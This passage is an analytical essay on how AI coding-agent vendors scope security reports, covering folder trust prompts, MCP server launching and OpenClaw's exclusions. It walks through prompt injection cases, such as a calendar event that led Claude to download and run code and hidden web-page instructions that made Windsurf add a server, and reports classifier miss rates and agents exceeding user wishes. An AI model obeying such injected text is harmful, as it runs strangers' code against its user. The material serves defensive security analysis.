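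The second condition is harder to meet. A library that alters source files leaves changes that nobody can explain, while an agent presents its changes as requested work. The changed lines remain visible, so the commentator practiceoverflow (2026) goes too far in *When "Expected Behavior" Means RCE* by calling OpenAI's position "technically correct and operationally meaningless" because ordinary malware cannot tell an automated reviewer to lie. But NVIDIA expects that human reviewers will not keep up with the amount of code agents write, and a reviewer who depends on summaries would have missed the pause. The agent's code also stays in the project after the developer finds and removes the bad library.

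OpenAI's mention of model APIs answers another objection, that plain-language instructions can adapt to any project while conventional malware has to be written for its target. OpenAI seems to mean that malware can already adapt in the same way by calling a language model over the internet. But the agent in NVIDIA's test had no internet access, so malware there could not have called an outside model, though it could influence the model the agent was already using.

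Signing the instruction files might prevent such tampering, but somebody would have to decide who may sign a file that programmers, agents and automated jobs all edit. That is another reason OpenAI's refusal to make changes was defensible. It would have been better if OpenAI had also listed the conditions under which the added harm is small, because customers use Codex in projects very different from NVIDIA's.

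The argument also applies only when the dependency is already malicious. Cline's issue-sorting agent gave strangers a new way to run code.

The first condition, that the dependency could have done the same alone, fails when an agent has more access than the code it runs. Suppose the office assistant runs its small spreadsheet programs in a sandbox, with no network connection and no access to the employee's mail. A malicious library in one of those programs could steal very little by itself. But it could add a line to the program's output telling the assistant to forward last month's contracts, and the assistant can read and send the employee's mail. The more tightly the sandbox confines the code, the more an attacker gains by steering the agent instead, which weakens the case for declaring the attack out of scope.

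## Coding agents and the decision to trust a folder

The makers of the office assistant also chose to accept any settings and code in a folder that the employee has marked as trusted. They borrowed this exclusion from programming tools. In an arrangement called workspace trust, a code editor such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) asks users once whether they trust a folder and accepts its configuration if they agree.

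Coding agents have copied VS Code's approach to trusting folders. Nizry writes in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows a similar approach. IBM's agent, Bob, asks before it loads any configuration from a new folder. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes an option to trust the parent folder instead, along with every folder inside it.

### What a trusted folder can do

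Programmers usually keep a project in a repository, a folder that also holds the history of its changes and any parallel versions, called branches. A team can store settings for a coding agent there so that everyone who opens the project gets the same setup. Anthropic recommends this for permission rules, hooks and MCP servers. Permission rules set what the agent may do without asking. Hooks are commands that run automatically at fixed moments, such as after the agent edits a file. An MCP server gives the agent extra tools and can be a program that the agent starts on the user's computer. Project settings generally override the user's own, and most changes to project settings take effect in a running session.

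This is convenient for a new colleague, who can open the folder and start work, but also for an attacker who can get somebody to open a folder. In *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report for the security company Adversa AI, Utevsky points out that a project's MCP server runs outside any sandbox with all the user's privileges. It can read login keys and the source code of unrelated projects, and it starts before the agent has done anything.

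### Before and after acceptance

Anthropic treats the trust prompt as the security boundary for everything a project configures. It fixes flaws that let a project's code run before the user accepts the prompt, but considers the boundary to be working as designed if the code runs afterwards.

Anthropic has fixed several flaws of the first kind. According to Miggo's *CVE 2025 59536*, a bug in the startup prompt let Claude Code run a project's code before the user accepted it. Utevsky dates the fix to October 2025. OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) describes a later flaw, CVE-2026-33068. Claude Code read its permission mode from settings files, including the repository's own, before deciding whether to show the prompt, so a malicious repository could prevent the prompt from appearing by selecting a permissive mode. Anthropic fixed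 this in version 2.1.53.

A flaw that came between those two let a repository redirect Claude Code's traffic before the prompt appeared. Penligent's *Claude Code Security Bypass Research* notes that this could have leaked the user's API key, the credential used to bill the user for access to the model.

Nizry, a researcher at the software company Sonar, found more ways for a repository to start programs before Claude Code showed its trust prompt. Claude Code ran git, the program that manages repositories, to collect basic information before the prompt, and a repository's git configuration can name other programs for git to run. Anthropic removed the git command involved, but Nizry then found another that Claude Code still ran too early. Some of Claude Code's own project settings could also start programs before the prompt. Anthropic had fixed all of these problems by 16 December 2025.

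The git problem had occurred before. Nizry notes that the same innocent-looking command had let attackers bypass the trust prompt in VS Code, and a similar flaw had affected the JetBrains editors. Both makers had fixed their flaws by about the start of 2022. Anthropic adopted the editors' prompt and repeated one of their mistakes, although the earlier cases were public.

Anthropic's rule is at least easy to test, because a researcher can watch what runs before the user presses a key, and neither side has to argue about intentions. The later disputes were about what the user agrees to by pressing it.

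### What the prompt tells the user

Utevsky compared four coding agents that run in a terminal: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four started a project's MCP servers once the user trusted the folder, and all four preselected the option to trust it, so the user only had to press Enter.

When asking the user to trust a folder, Gemini CLI warned about the project's servers and listed them by name. Cursor CLI gave a warning without a list, while Copilot CLI and Claude Code asked only a general question. Claude Code asked, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and noted that it would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". A server can reach any file on the computer that the user can, so "here" understated the access the user was granting.

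Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt for trusting a folder included a warning that a project's server file could run code, and an option to trust the folder with the servers switched off. Anthropic removed both the warning and the option.

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, because a user who accepts the prompt has consented to the whole project configuration. Utevsky does not contest that boundary, but objects that people can't consent to something the prompt does not mention, and that a reasonable user would take "trust this folder" to be about the code inside it.

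Utevsky also found that Claude Code's warnings were inconsistent. It showed a second warning, in red and with "No, exit" preselected, if a project tried to switch on the mode in which Claude acts without asking. It showed no second warning if a project approved its own MCP servers, even though such servers run without any decision by Claude. Anthropic answered that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them. That answer is consistent with Anthropic's threat model, but it does not explain why users should get less warning about the more direct danger.

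Better wording would help some users more than others. Gemini CLI lists server names, but the repository's author chooses them, so the list is useful only if the author names the servers honestly. Many developers open a project to build and run it, which executes its author's code anyway, so the agent adds little risk for them. OpenAI made a similar argument about compromised dependencies in Codex. The argument does not hold for a developer who starts an agent to find out whether unfamiliar code is safe. That developer does not intend to run the project, and may reasonably think that asking an agent to read it is the cautious choice.

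Once Utevsky found the same behaviour in four products, the problem looked more like a convention than a bug in Claude Code. According to the report, a researcher can disclose a vulnerability to a vendor, "but not a convention". Utevsky proposes that agents ignore any approval of MCP servers that comes from inside the repository, and ask about each new server separately, with refusal as the default. Employers can already impose something close to this on Claude Code through centrally managed settings, which a repository can't override. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects usually have no IT department to do this for them, and they receive more code from strangers than most employees do.

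### Later branches and outside contributions

A second dispute, in August 2026, concerned how long trust lasts. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a maintainer who trusts their own repository. Months later, a stranger offers a fix as a pull request, a proposed change that arrives on its own branch. The maintainer switches to that branch to review it and opens Claude Code. The branch contains a new server definition that uses the name of a well-known testing tool, and Claude Code starts the attacker's program before the maintainer types anything. This happened even when nobody had signed in to an account.

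Anthropic replied that this was working as designed. Trust in a folder covers its configuration and anything later checked out into it, including other branches. Protection against a malicious change to a repository the user already trusts is "outside the threat model of the trust prompt". Anthropic added that VS Code works the same way and does not ask again when new content arrives.

Immersive Labs accepts that description of VS Code but argues that the threat model is wrong, because trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone proposes for it. It also contrasts an editor, in which the user opens a file, with an agent, in which the content can execute. This contrast is overstated, because some VS Code features can also run a project's code. That is why VS Code has a trust prompt and why its restricted mode turns off tasks and debugging.

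A more telling difference is that VS Code has a restricted mode, which lets a person who declines to trust a folder still open it and read the code. Immersive Labs reports that declining in Claude Code means not using it in that folder at all, so a maintainer who wants help with a review has to grant full trust. Anthropic could have designed this differently. Mistral designed its Vibe agent to ignore a project's configuration until the user trusts the folder, while still applying the user's own. Vibe's trust prompt also lists the configuration files it has found, and Mistral tells users to review them as they would any other code.

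Immersive Labs proposes that, when the user grants trust, the agent should store a fingerprint of each configuration file that can cause code to run. At every launch, the agent would compare the files with their fingerprints. If a file had changed, the agent would withdraw trust, name the file and ask the user again whether to trust the folder. The maintainer in the example would then learn that the branch had changed the server file.

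Immersive Labs concedes that an attacker already on the computer could alter the stored fingerprints, and that users would click through some of the new prompts. The first problem hardly matters, since such an attacker has other options. The second is more serious in a team that changes its configuration every week. Checking only at launch would also miss some changes in Claude Code, which reloads most settings during a session. Even so, the proposal would take little work to implement, and users would see the prompt at the right moment, when something that can run code has changed. LangChain's *HookTrustScreen* documents a related choice in another coding agent, where a user can approve either the current contents of a project's hooks file for one session or the workspace permanently.

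The office assistant would have the same problem. An employee might trust a shared project folder in January, when only colleagues could write to it. If the firm gives a supplier write access in March, the assistant will accept the supplier's settings because the employee trusted the folder in January.

### Pipelines with nobody to ask

Many teams also run coding agents in automated pipelines, for example to review each pull request. This is called headless use because there is no screen to show a prompt on. Cline's issue-sorting agent ran this way. A pipeline often holds credentials for publishing software, and its work may be mostly reading contributions from strangers.

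Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a vulnerability in Anthropic's official package for running Claude Code in GitHub Actions. When the package worked on a pull request, it fetched the contributor's branch and approved all of the project's MCP servers in advance. An attacker could define a server in a pull request and wait for someone with sufficient privileges to trigger the job, for instance by commenting. The attacker's program would then run with access to all the workflow's secrets.

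Tenable reported this on 12 February 2026. The next day an automated triage system classified it as a configuration issue, not a vulnerability. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report with a low severity, later raised it to medium, and confirmed a fix on 24 March. Anthropic was right to change its mind, and the change fits its general position. If a project's configuration is legitimate because someone accepted it, that justification doesn't cover a job in which nobody accepted anything.

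The extent of the fix is less clear. Six weeks later, Utevsky reported that the official package still approved project servers automatically, and published a test in which a pipeline's secrets reached an outside address without human action. Utevsky does not say which version of the package the test used, and Tenable says only that the fix seemed to work. They may have tested different cases.

Anthropic's documentation treats headless runs as the developer's responsibility. Anthropic tells developers who run Claude Code this way in a repository they didn't write to decide first what it may run on their machine, and lists ways to exclude the project's settings, hooks and servers. The advice is useful, but developers have to find it and act on it, because headless runs load the project's servers without asking by default.

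Anthropic made the opposite choice in a similar case. If a script tries to start a background session in a folder that nobody has trusted, Claude Code stops with an error. Applying this rule to every pipeline would break many of them, because each job typically starts from a fresh copy with no record of trust, which is presumably why Anthropic did not do it. A pipeline could still require its owner to state once, outside the repository, that project servers may start.

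Until then, the safest course is to follow Utevsky's recommendation to run the agent only on changes that somebody has already reviewed and to keep valuable credentials away from it. That gives up part of the benefit, because many teams want the agent to do the first review. The same advice applies to agents from other companies, since Google's and OpenAI's agents were also vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues, as Cline was.

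### Whether users review what they approve

Workspace trust assumes that a person thinks before accepting. Anthropic has published evidence on a related question, how carefully people approve an agent's individual actions. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts and described a fatigue in which people stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

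A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the prompts concern routine commands. If 97% of them are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more earlier prompts.

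Developers at work are probably more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing at risk. But they would have to be much more careful for the prompt to be a strong defence. Some have stopped using it entirely, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts.

Anthropic responded by giving the reviewer's job to a second model, called a classifier. In auto mode, the classifier blocks actions it judges unsafe. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the files the agent has read, so neither a persuasive agent nor a malicious file can easily influence its decisions. The classifier doesn't check some safe actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project. It blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands (89%).

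Its record elsewhere is good but uneven. In March it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is about nine cases, too few for a precise rate. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle out data. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it too, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7% after some improvements.

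A third company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Claude models without that protection.

In March Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for somebody who carefully checks every action. By August it was comparing the classifier with the average user, and on 14 August it began making auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans. Anthropic now describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code. The company tested an assumption about its users, found it weak and redesigned the product. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

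But the user still has to decide whether to trust a folder, because the classifier reviews the agent's actions and a project's server starts before the agent does anything. By default, the classifier also trusts the repository the user is working in. One of its standard rules blocks the agent from running code cloned from outside repositories, but accepting the trust prompt may let such a repository start a program directly.

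The approval figures do not cover the trust prompt, which appears once per repository rather than dozens of times an hour, so people may well read it more carefully. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those plan rejections must reflect taste rather than caution, but the gap suggests that a rare prompt about something specific gets more attention. That favours the Immersive Labs proposal over the current arrangement, in which the prompt is rare but gives little detail about what will run. Utevsky thinks developers click through trust prompts without reading them, which is plausible, but the report gives no measurements.

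It is also reasonable to leave this decision to the user, who may know where a repository came from and who can write to it, which a classifier usually can't know. A model could still read the configuration and explain in a sentence what those settings would start, so that the user knows what they are deciding on.

### What has changed since the reports

Anthropic has changed several details since May. Utevsky reported a trust prompt that listed nothing. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, the prompt now lists the permission rules a folder would grant and any extra directories the agent could use. It also lists hooks and helper commands when a user moves a running session into an untrusted folder. Claude Code now runs git to inspect a settings file only after the user has trusted the folder, which avoids the kind of flaw Nizry found.

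Anthropic says that interactive sessions show a separate approval prompt for MCP servers, but Immersive Labs had reported that the server in its demonstration started without one. Anthropic may have changed the behaviour after August, or the server may already have been approved on the test machine. Anthropic also says that a cloned repository cannot approve its own servers, but this protection applies only until the user trusts the folder. After that, approvals stored in the repository appear to count, so the central complaint in TrustFall still seems valid.

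Some newer protections limit the damage after a user trusts a folder. If a project's configuration tries to pass certain credentials to a remote server, such as the user's Anthropic key, Claude Code sends an empty value instead. This does not protect against a program that runs locally, but it shows that Anthropic is willing to add defences behind the trust boundary that its threat model does not require. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, reports a similar change to OpenAI's Codex, which in August gained a check that blocks the use of credentials in untrusted repositories.

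Headless sessions still load a project's servers without asking, and trust still covers the whole repository, except for any separate repository nested inside it. Anthropic documents both rules, but its permissions page does not explain that a maintainer's original decision to trust the repository also covers a stranger's later pull request. Anthropic said this plainly in its reply to Immersive Labs, which published the reply.

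## Tool connectors that leave safety to the host and the user

Much of the danger in trusting a folder comes from the MCP servers that its configuration can start. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation a year later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, OpenAI, Google and most makers of AI coding tools have adopted the protocol, while Anthropic still maintains the reference SDKs, the libraries that developers build on.

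### What the protocol asks of each part

The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude's desktop app or a code editor. For each server it connects to, the host creates a client to handle that connection. The servers supply the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for permissions, user consent and security policy. It leaves the complicated work to the host so that servers can be extremely easy to build.

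A server also should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host controls whatever passes between them. This limits what a server can read much more than what it can influence. For example, a calendar server returns the text of an event, and the host passes it to the model. The model may then copy part of it into a request to a different server, so text can pass between the two servers even though neither can see into the other.

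Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a model discover and call tools by itself, and recommends but does not require that a human be able to deny a call. It says there "SHOULD" always be such a human. In internet standards, a capitalised SHOULD is a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason, while a capitalised MUST is a requirement. The overview of the protocol's previous revision said that hosts "must" obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but this was not a formal requirement either, because the word was in lower case and the same page gave such words their formal meaning only in capitals.

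The overview also acknowledged that MCP "cannot enforce" its security principles at the protocol level. This limit seems hard to avoid, because a protocol governs the messages between programs, and a host that never asks its user for consent can send the same messages as one that always does.

### Remote servers and local programs

Some servers run on another company's machines, and the host reaches them over a network. Others are programs on the user's own computer. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes how the client launches such a program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio), the basic text channels that an operating system gives every program.

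A malicious remote server receives only what the host sends it, so it usually has to act through the model to reach anything else. A malicious local server normally runs with the user's privileges, so it does not have to.

Under a declared exclusion in MCP's security policy, the SDK does not defend a client against a malicious local server over stdio, or a local server against a malicious client. According to the policy, a malicious server can already run any code "by virtue of being run". Anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges has to enforce that isolation themselves, because stdio "is not a sandbox". Reports of sandbox escapes remain in scope, as do flaws in the same code that an attacker can reach over a network.

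Makers of individual servers also exclude some risks. HashiCorp offers an MCP server for Vault, its product for storing passwords and other secrets. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes the inherent vulnerabilities of the underlying AI model, which HashiCorp cannot fix. It does warn customers about "tool shadowing", in which a malicious server overrides a tool from a trusted server that the user has also connected. The MCP specification recommends unique tool names only within a single server, so two servers may both offer a tool called "search", and it recommends that the client distinguish between them.

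Each of these exclusions is reasonable for the party that made it. But if the server's maker excludes the model and the protocol's maintainers exclude the server, only the host and the user are left to deal with what happens when a model uses several servers together.

### A calendar event that ran code

In February 2026 the browser-security company LayerX published an attack on Claude Desktop Extensions that depended on such a combination. These extensions are local MCP servers that users of Claude's desktop app can install with one click. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reports that the extensions run outside any sandbox with full privileges on the computer.

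The researchers gave Claude access to Google Calendar and to an extension that could run commands. They created a calendar event with instructions to download a project from the internet and run its build file, then asked Claude to check their latest events and "take care of it". Claude followed the instructions, and the downloaded code ran. This was a prompt injection even though the instructions were not hidden or disguised, because Claude treated a calendar entry as if the user had written it. The vague request made that mistake easier to make.

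LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, and rated its severity 10, the maximum score. The attack works only on people who have both a source of outside text and a tool that runs code, and LayerX does not say how many of the 10,000 users had combined the two.

Anthropic declined to fix the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes the company's reply that the attack "falls outside our current threat model" because the integration is a local development tool and users choose which servers to run and what to permit. A spokesperson added that a victim would have to install these tools intentionally and allow them to run without prompts. That permission probably explains why LayerX saw no confirmation prompt during the attack.

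Anthropic has a point about the prompts. A user who lets a command-running tool act without asking has removed the main check on it and should expect it to run commands. The spokesperson also advised users to be as careful with MCP servers as with any third-party software. That is good advice against a malicious extension, but neither connector in LayerX's test was malicious. A careful user could have examined both, found nothing wrong, and still been open to the attack.

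To avoid the problem, users would have to consider what each connector could do with text from every other one, which means checking 45 pairs for ten connectors. The host is much better placed to do this, since it has the list of installed connectors and handles every message between the model and the servers. The current specification gives the host control of interactions between servers for much the same reason. In LayerX's test the host was Anthropic's own app, so Anthropic was leaving users a job that the protocol assigns to the host.

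It is less clear what the host should do. Asking before every command would bring back the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured in Claude Code. The host could ask only when outside text has entered the conversation, but an assistant that handles mail and calendars reads outside text in almost every session. A sandbox would limit the damage, but people install a command-running tool so that it can act on their computer. An easier first step would be to warn users at installation when a new connector, combined with those already installed, would allow text from strangers to cause code to run.

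LayerX advises against using any MCP connectors on systems where security matters. That goes too far, because someone who connects only a calendar is not exposed to this attack. The office assistant, however, reads invitations and runs small programs without any added connectors, so its makers could not say that the customer had chosen the dangerous combination.

### Starting any program on request

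The second dispute was about how a local server starts. OX Security, which sells software security tools, contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and published its findings in April as *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. To start a local server, a developer gives the SDK a command, and the SDK runs it. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run. OX reports the same behaviour in the official SDKs for every supported programming language.

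This is harmless when the developer writes the command, but dangerous when an application builds it from text that somebody else supplied, because that person can then run anything on the application's machine.

OX wanted Anthropic to change the SDKs, and suggested limiting launches to approved commands or to servers declared in a manifest, a fixed description written in advance. It also suggested making developers switch on a setting, with a name that made the danger obvious, before the SDK would accept arbitrary commands. Anthropic declined. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a rival product for securing agents, quotes Anthropic's answer that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default".

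Other companies gave similar answers. LangChain, whose software for building agents uses the same launch mechanism, said application authors must check input from untrusted sources. The makers of FastMCP, another framework, said the specification calls for starting a program. Cursor pointed out that its users have to accept any change to the configuration file. Google described the behaviour in Gemini CLI as a known issue rather than as correct, but planned no fix in the near term.

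After OX's first report, Anthropic amended its security guidance to recommend using MCP adapters "with caution", according to SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*. A warning that brief gives developers very little to act on. The policy's current wording is better because it identifies the trust boundary, explains the exclusion and assigns responsibility for isolation.

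### What happened downstream

OX made more than 30 disclosures to other projects, including LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM that lets users build AI applications on a web page. LangFlow's settings page accepted local MCP servers, and anyone who could reach the page could get a session token without logging in. LangFlow's developers had designed it to run on a user's own machine, but OX found 915 copies open to the internet. OX reported the flaw on 11 January and got a direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

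The web page for Letta, a service for building agents with memory, offered customers only remote servers, but its backend still accepted local ones. OX logged in as a customer, altered an outgoing request, and ran a command on Letta's live system. Letta's developers may have believed that leaving local servers off the page was enough to prevent customers from using them.

Flowise is a similar tool whose developers knew about the danger. They allowed only certain programs and removed special characters from the input, but OX got past this in one step by using a legitimate option of one of the allowed programs.

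In the code editor Windsurf, the agent could edit the file that lists its MCP servers. A web page with hidden instructions could get the agent to add a server, which then started immediately. OX calls this attack "zero-click", although in its account the victim first visits a malicious site and copies a prompt from it.

LiteLLM, the package that attackers compromised in March, was also affected. LiteLLM (2026) explains that a logged-in user with permission to add MCP servers could run commands on the machine hosting LiteLLM. A second catalogue entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), covers a feature for testing a server before saving it, which checked for a valid key but not the user's role, so an ordinary user could exploit it. Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in LiteLLM* reports that attackers are exploiting this flaw.

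LiteLLM's fix includes a list of seven permitted launchers, including Python. Python can run any code it is given, so the list has the same weakness that OX found in Flowise, and restricting who can add a server probably matters more.

SecurityWeek wrote that developers had patched more than ten serious vulnerabilities as a result of the research. OX's own table marks only three of its ten rows as patched, and it gives two different products the same CVE number.

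### How far the download counts measure exposure

OX's headline figures are more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers. Flyingpenguin attributes about 73 million of the downloads to Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP. These counts overlap because FastMCP is built on the SDK, so installing FastMCP normally downloads both. Automated downloads also inflate the totals, as they did for the malicious LiteLLM releases. In July, MCP's maintainers reported in Model Context Protocol (2026) that developers were downloading its main SDKs close to half a billion times a month, over three times OX's total, but this doesn't mean that the number of people in danger had grown in proportion.

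The larger problem is that downloads don't show how people use the software. A programmer who writes a fixed launch command into a private tool downloads the same SDK as a company that accepts commands from strangers, but only the company is vulnerable. Better evidence comes from the slightly more than 7,000 servers that OX Security could see on the public internet. OX calls them "publicly accessible", while flyingpenguin says that OX confirmed them as vulnerable. The firmest figure is the six live services on which OX ran commands. The number of exposed servers is probably in the thousands rather than the hundreds of thousands, though some of them hold credentials for many people's accounts.

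### Whose duty it should be

Anthropic is right that a protocol for starting local programs has to start them. A client can't tell whether a program supports MCP without starting it, unless it has a separate record such as a manifest, which weakens flyingpenguin's complaint that the SDK executes before it validates. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, the security company ARMO argued that stdio is no more dangerous than installing a package from npm.

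In a related objection, a software developer commenting on the Tom's Hardware article argued that restricting the launch command achieves nothing if the attacker also supplies the server, because the attacker can move the malicious code there. This is correct for the poisoned marketplace listings that OX also tested, but it does not apply to LangFlow or LiteLLM, where the attacker supplied only text in a web request. The comparison with npm also fails in those two cases, because few companies let website visitors choose which packages to install on their servers.

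The policy's reason for the exclusion is that a malicious server can already run code because somebody ran it. This is convincing if the person who chose the server also owns the computer. Anthropic assumed the same in its reply to LayerX, which described a local tool in the user's own environment. These cases differ because, on a shared web service, one person chooses the command and another owns the machine. DTLS had a similar problem because its designers reused advice that was reasonable only under the conditions of TLS.

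Anthropic could fairly answer that developers who reuse a component in a new setting have to check its assumptions, but they can do that only if they know what the assumptions are. The specification's current page on stdio explains how to start, message and stop a server, but contains no warning about commands from untrusted people. A developer who reads that page and uses the SDK correctly could still miss the danger. So many teams have made this mistake that the documentation seems partly at fault, even if each team was also careless.

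OX's proposed setting would have put the warning in the code, where developers would see it, but it would have been only a partial solution. An SDK generally can't distinguish a programmer's command from a stranger's, so it would have to require the setting from everyone who passes in a variable, and many would copy it from an example without thinking. Still, Anthropic could have added it with little work, and anyone reviewing an application could have searched for it. An approved list of commands looks less useful after Flowise. On balance, Anthropic was right to keep the launch mechanism, but it should have made the developer's duty much harder to overlook.

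### What the specification says now

The July 2026 revision of MCP still has clients launch local servers in the same way. MCP's *Security Best Practices* now requires applications that offer one-click installation of a local server to show the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. It recommends a sandbox but does not require one. The installation rule would have little effect on an attack like the one on Windsurf, where the agent added the server by editing a file and nobody clicked to install anything.

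The revision also gives developers of remote servers more to do. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. For example, MCP no longer tracks sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to send back each time. If the server requires users to log in, it must then check that the identifier belongs to the person using it. If the developer forgets this check, one customer could open another's basket.

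The Model Context Protocol project has a security group whose open questions include how to isolate local servers and how a client can verify the programs it starts. The group is also considering what should happen when a server's tools change after a user has approved it, and whether the user should have to approve it again. HashiCorp warns its customers about such changes. The makers of the office assistant have in effect decided against requiring a second approval, because they trust every later update to a connector that the customer has installed.

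## OpenClaw: one trusted operator and a list of reports not accepted

OpenClaw, the agent that an attacker installed on developers' computers through Cline in February, is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and message through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other apps. It can run commands, edit files, fetch web pages and send messages in its owner's name. Peter Steinberger started it as an experiment in Vienna, and a non-profit foundation now develops it. Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* reports that OpenClaw had 200,000 GitHub stars in mid-February 2026 and calls it probably the fastest-growing open-source project in history.

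A program called the gateway connects the messaging apps to the agent and its tools. Owners can extend the agent with skills, which other people publish on a marketplace called ClawHub, and with plugins, which run inside the gateway.

### One person, one gateway

The longest version of OpenClaw's *SECURITY.md* lists 18 kinds of report that the maintainers do not accept as vulnerabilities. The four most relevant here are exposure to the public internet, harm between operators who share a gateway but do not trust each other, prompt injection alone, and attacks that require write access to files OpenClaw trusts. The maintainers accept a report of prompt injection only if the attack also gets past another control, such as a login check, a tool policy or a sandbox. The trusted files include OpenClaw's settings and its memory, the notes that the agent keeps between conversations.

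These exclusions fit together because the maintainers assume that each gateway serves one trusted person. That person has no reason to let strangers reach the control panel. Anyone who logs in to the gateway counts as its operator, so the gateway does not protect operators from one another. Anyone who can edit the owner's files already has the owner's access. Chromium makes the same argument about attackers who have logged in as the user. The maintainers also tell readers to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, and to rely on the controls around it. If an injection doesn't bypass any of those controls, it has only made the agent do something its owner allowed.

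OpenClaw's maintainers warn in their security guide that if everyone in a company's Slack workspace can message one agent, any of them can get it to run its tools and perhaps to leak the files and passwords it holds. They recommend separate gateways for people who don't trust each other, ideally on separate machines.

Another, much vaguer entry excludes "using OpenClaw in ways that the docs recommend not to", so its meaning changes whenever somebody edits the documentation. The documentation is long, and parts of it contradict each other.

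### Whether an injection has anything to cross

The exclusion for prompt injection depends on the other controls being switched on, but the most important one, the sandbox, is off by default. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* and SECURITY.md both state this, and according to the README, tools run directly on the owner's computer in the main session unless the owner configures a sandbox. A diagram in the current threat model appears to conflict with this, because it labels a sandbox built with Docker, a tool for running programs in isolated containers, as the default. The label probably refers to the default type of sandbox, since *Sandboxing* states that owners get Docker if they switch sandboxing on without choosing another type.

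OpenClaw's documents also conflict over approval prompts. Its trust page says the agent refuses commands outside an approved list unless the owner agrees. *Security trust model* says that, for a single trusted operator, the agent intentionally runs commands on the host computer without asking by default. The trust page is probably older, since it describes writing a threat model as a future task.

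With these defaults, an instruction hidden in a web page could make the agent run a command on the owner's computer without crossing any boundary that the maintainers recognise. SECURITY.md also excludes reports whose only claim is that a command ran on the host while the sandbox was off. This exclusion therefore covers the most harm for owners who keep the default settings.

OpenClaw has reasonable grounds for its defaults. *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading* describes users who face so many prompts that they switch them off within minutes. Owners can also bring some attacks back into scope by turning on the sandbox, because an injection that escapes it counts as a vulnerability. Most messaging channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, which the owner has to approve before the agent will process that person's messages. But pairing doesn't restrict who writes the web pages or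 emails that the agent reads.

The same issue complicates Steinberger's criticism of *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. In OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, he objects that the researchers disabled guardrails, allowed broad access to the command line and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. He is right that OpenClaw is not designed for agents shared with untrusted people. But the default setup does not include a sandbox and, according to the current documentation, has no approval prompts for commands either.

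The makers of the office assistant made nearly the same exclusion when they decided that a message steering the assistant into a permitted action was not a vulnerability. OpenClaw's version is better because it identifies the controls whose failure would count as a vulnerability. It would be better still if it listed which of those controls are off by default.

### Real threats that nobody can report

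SECURITY.md gained its out-of-scope section on 30 January 2026, according to OpenClaw's revision history, and the February version excluded prompt injection attacks altogether. Yet OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026), dated 4 February, states, "Nothing is explicitly out of scope for this threat model." It rates the remaining risk from direct prompt injection, where the attacker messages the agent, as critical, because OpenClaw could detect such attacks but not block them. It rates the risk from indirect injection, through web pages or emails, as high. Ranking direct injection above indirect is a little odd for an assistant with one owner, because the content the agent reads is a greater threat than the few people allowed to message it.

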